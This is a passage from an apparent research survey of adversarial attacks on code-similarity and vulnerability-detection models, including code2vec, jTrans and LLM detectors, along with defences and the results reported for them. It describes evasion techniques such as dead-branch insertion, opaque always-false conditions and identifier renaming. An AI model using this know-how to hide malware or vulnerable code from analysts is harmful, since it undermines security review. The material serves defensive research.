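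| Flags known bad functions, skips trusted ones and reads the rest | A malicious function loses its bad match and gains a trusted one | Both |

The important difference between the rows is what happens to code that matches nothing. It passes in the first two rows and gets a closer look in the third. In the last row, an untargeted success only sends the function to manual review, though that may be enough for the attacker if nobody has time to review it.

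A check against trusted functions also needs a minimum score. A search always returns a top ten, so without a minimum every function would match something on the list.

### Is one goal the more practical threat?

Chen and colleagues call targeted attacks the more practical threat because they "align closely with real-world adversarial goals". Their three examples are hiding plagiarized code, making malware resemble harmless software, and attributing known vulnerabilities to unrelated functions. The last two need a target, but plagiarized code only has to stop matching its source.

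Capozzi, Tang and colleagues describe a typical use for each goal but don't rank the two. Their example of a practical untargeted attack is slipping a known vulnerable function into firmware. Chen and colleagues use almost the same scenario to demonstrate a targeted attack, in which the vulnerable function has to pass for a particular harmless one. If the defender only searches for known vulnerabilities, an untargeted attack is enough.

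I think the untargeted goal fits more of the uses researchers give for these models. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues list finding known vulnerabilities, recognizing malware routines, detecting copyright infringement and identifying library functions. Only the last involves code that an analyst might trust and skip. Untargeted attacks also succeed more often and transfer better, so an attacker who could use either would normally choose the untargeted one. Targeted attacks make the most sense where analysts carefully review unmatched code, but neither study measures how common that is.

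### What the OpenSSL test shows

In the OpenSSL test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used functions that security patches had modified to fix five vulnerabilities, two from 2023 and three from 2024. Their attack on jTrans raised the average similarity to the chosen harmless functions from 0.869 to 0.917, compared with a pool average of 0.876. All five scores rose, by 0.031 to 0.077, but the function for CVE-2023-0215 ended only 0.012 above its pool average.

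This is evidence that an attacker can steer real vulnerable code towards a chosen function. We can't tell whether the code would also escape a vulnerability search, because the researchers don't report how similar the altered functions remained to their originals or variants. They also don't report ranks, so we don't know whether the harmless function would have appeared near the top of an analyst's results.

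jTrans compares embeddings by cosine similarity, so raising the score against the target from 0.869 to 0.917 means reducing the angle between the embeddings from about 29.7° to 23.5°. Turning the altered function's embedding 6.2° straight towards the target would be enough, and the function would still score about 0.99 against its original. The real edits probably turned the embedding further, since they are unlikely to have followed the direct path. But the published scores are compatible with an altered function that a search for the original would still find easily.

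The earlier untargeted results show that functions can be hidden from jTrans, but the OpenSSL attack wasn't designed to move functions away from their originals.

Chen and colleagues' other case study, on misclassifying types of vulnerability, has the same gap, because they don't report which type a classifier would have assigned. Across six pairs of types, average similarity to the chosen type rose from 0.859 to 0.953, and every pair ended above its pool average. (The paper's text gives the overall pool average as 0.883, but the six figures in its table average 0.912.) An attacker who wants to delay a patch might not need a particular type, since any less urgent one would do.

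### Training on altered programs

Yefet and colleagues tested several defences for code2vec against both targeted and untargeted attacks. In *adversarial training*, they used one step of the untargeted attack to alter a copy of each training program, and trained the model to give both the original and the copy the right name. This made training about three times slower.

They compared it with fine-tuning a trained model only on altered programs, hiding all variable names during training and use, and the filter described earlier, which blanks out a name that looks out of place. The table gives the share of methods on which each attack failed. F1 measures accuracy without an attack, and it starts at 100 because the researchers used only methods that the original model named correctly.

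| Defence | F1 | Renaming, untargeted | Renaming, target `run` | Unused variable, untargeted | Unused variable, target `run` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 51.52% | 22.83% | 77.63% |
| Filter for odd names | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% | 96.73% | 95.76% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% | 99.98% |
| Fine-tuning on altered programs | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% | 56.64% |
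| Training without names | 90.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper gives the undefended untargeted figure for unused variables as 21.83% in one table and 22.83% in another.)

Adversarial training without targeted examples also protected against targeted attacks. Resistance to renaming attacks aimed at `mergeFrom`, the easiest target before training, rose from 10.39% to 98.91%. For `clear`, it rose only from 82.80% to 85.09%. After training, resistance was lowest for `init` among the ten targets, at 78.17%, still above the 68.80% for untargeted attacks.

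We should expect this order with labels, where every targeted success is also an untargeted one. A model that resists every possible untargeted attack on 68.80% of methods must therefore resist every targeted attack on at least that share.

As with the target `load` earlier, imperfect searches can break this guarantee. With the filter in place, the untargeted attack that adds an unused variable failed slightly more often than the same attack aimed at `run`. The guarantee also sets only a minimum, so a defence can improve untargeted resistance and still make a particular target easier to reach. For attacks that add unused variables, fine-tuning raised untargeted resistance from 22.83% to 31.07% but lowered resistance to `run` from 77.63% to 56.64%.

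### Why similarity models need both tests

Similarity scores offer no such minimum, because a function can match its original and a target at once. If a model gives every pair of functions a score of 1, untargeted attacks always fail because the altered function still matches its original, but targeted attacks succeed without any edits. A model that gives 1 to byte-for-byte copies and 0 to everything else has the opposite weakness, since any edit is a successful untargeted attack but targeted attacks are impossible.

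Both models are useless, but training can push a real model towards either one. If training only teaches the model that altered functions still match their originals, the model may accept more false matches. A defence for both goals therefore needs to train on altered functions that should match and ones that shouldn't, and researchers have to test it on both kinds.

### Reducing reliance on control flow

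Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this in *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*. They built a tool that adds empty blocks and never-taken branches until two functions have identical control-flow graphs, and used it to test 11 models for both kinds of error.

The tests for missed matches started with two versions of a function that had the same graph and changed the graph of one. The tests for false matches gave two different functions the same graph. The table shows results for five of the models, using a pool of 128. Before the change, the model ranked the right function first in every case.

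| Model | Missed match: right function loses first place | False match: wrong function takes first place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 65.3% | 28.6% |
| GMN | 64.1% | 31.7% |
| SAFE | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Trex | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| jTrans | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The false-match test allows edits to both functions, but a real attacker usually can't edit the function on the defender's list. Neither test included a search for the edits that would fool a model most.

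SAFE, Trex and jTrans don't use the control-flow graph, which explains why they did so well. But ignoring the graph isn't a sufficient defence, because the guided untargeted attack by Capozzi, Tang and colleagues pushed 96% to 98% of a function's versions out of the top ten on the same three models.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. In random samples of 400,000 training pairs, pairs with identical graphs were 28 to 42 times more likely to be the same function than two different functions. A model can therefore learn that identical graphs mean the same function. To correct this, they made 50,000 pairs of different functions with identical graphs and fine-tuned six models on these pairs and the original data.

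The fine-tuned models ranked the right function first more often in ordinary searches, by 0.8 to 7.7 percentage points on average depending on the model. They also made fewer errors when the researchers split one or two blocks of a function at random and sometimes added branches. With a pool of 128, GMN's error rate fell from 46.1% to 32.8%, and that of OrderMatters, another graph-based model, fell from 50.5% to 28.8%. Gemini's fell less, from 51.6% to 46.1%.

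The new training examples taught the models to avoid false matches, but the robustness test afterwards measured only missed matches. Missed matches fell, which is encouraging because training against one error doesn't necessarily reduce the other. The researchers don't report repeating the false-match test on the fine-tuned models, so we don't know how much harder imitation became, even though the new examples address it most directly. They also didn't attack the fine-tuned models with a guided search.

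### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*VSIM* (Wang and Lin, February 2026) compares functions without a learned model. It works out the values that each function computes in registers and memory, discards those that reveal little about the function's behaviour, such as global addresses, and measures how many values two functions share, giving rare values more weight. In a search for known vulnerable functions in two routers' firmware, it ranked the right functions higher on average than GMN did.

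This shows that the method works across different compilers and processors. However, Wang and Lin report no adversarial tests for either goal, and they leave obfuscated programs to future work. The method takes values from all of a function's basic blocks, so code that never runs might still affect the score. An attacker could perhaps add a target function's rare values to imitate it, or add unrelated values to weaken the match with the original.

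Chen and colleagues suggest several defences against their targeted attack but test none of them. These include making it harder for explainers to find the instructions that matter, and *smoothing*, which combines a model's answers on several randomly changed copies of the input. They also discuss tools that detect an attack from its pattern of queries. Such tools could catch attacks of either kind that query the model, since both send it many similar functions. But an attacker can avoid detection by building adversarial examples on another model, which works much better for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones.

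The evidence is better for language models that label source code as vulnerable or safe. *Security of Language Models for Code*, a 2024 review, found that most defences for code language models change the input or the training. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tests both approaches against attacks that help vulnerable code escape detection. The targeted and untargeted goals coincide here because there are only two labels, but a defence that resists evasion doesn't necessarily resist attempts to cause false alarms.

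Smoothing helped little, lowering the success rate of attacks that rename identifiers from 43.49% to 34.57% on Llama 3.1 8B and by less than three percentage points on two other models. Fine-tuning Llama on adversarial examples had mixed results, shown below. These results come from new attacks built against the fine-tuned model, which is a stricter test than reusing the old ones.

| Where the attack hides its text | Success before fine-tuning | Success after |
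|---|---|---|
| Comments | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Code excluded by `ifdef` | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Macros | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Branches that never run | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Identifiers | 43.49% | 89.56% |

The training examples included all five kinds of edit, but attacks that edit identifiers still became twice as successful. A defence can therefore fail against some kinds of edit even when there is only one possible wrong answer.

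### Removing dead code before analysis

Many attacks insert code that never runs, so an obvious defence is to delete such code before giving the program to the model. Yefet and colleagues considered this for their unused variables, but pointed out that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. A line after a loop can depend on the loop ending, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

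A tool can still remove simple dead code. If a program sets `v` to 0 and then tests whether `v` is 1, tracking constants is enough to show that the branch never runs. An attacker can instead use a condition such as `x * (x + 1) % 2 == 1`, which is always false because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A tool that only tracks constants will keep that branch. Any tool also has to keep code it cannot prove is dead, since deleting code that does run could remove the vulnerability the analyst is looking for.

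Rewriting all code in a standard style is a broader version of the same idea. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports "very limited success" with it, though against a different threat, poisoned training data. Rewriting may partly work when the imposed style overlaps with the attacker's edits.

Even if a defence removed all code that never runs, attackers could still rename identifiers in source code or add instructions that do run but whose effects are undone. In the earlier tests on Gemini, SAFE and jTrans, adding such instructions alone hid functions as well as all four kinds of edit did together, but it was less effective for imitation. On those models, removing every branch that never runs would therefore hardly affect an attacker who wants to hide a function, and would lower the success rate of one who wants to imitate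 another function by at most about 15 percentage points.
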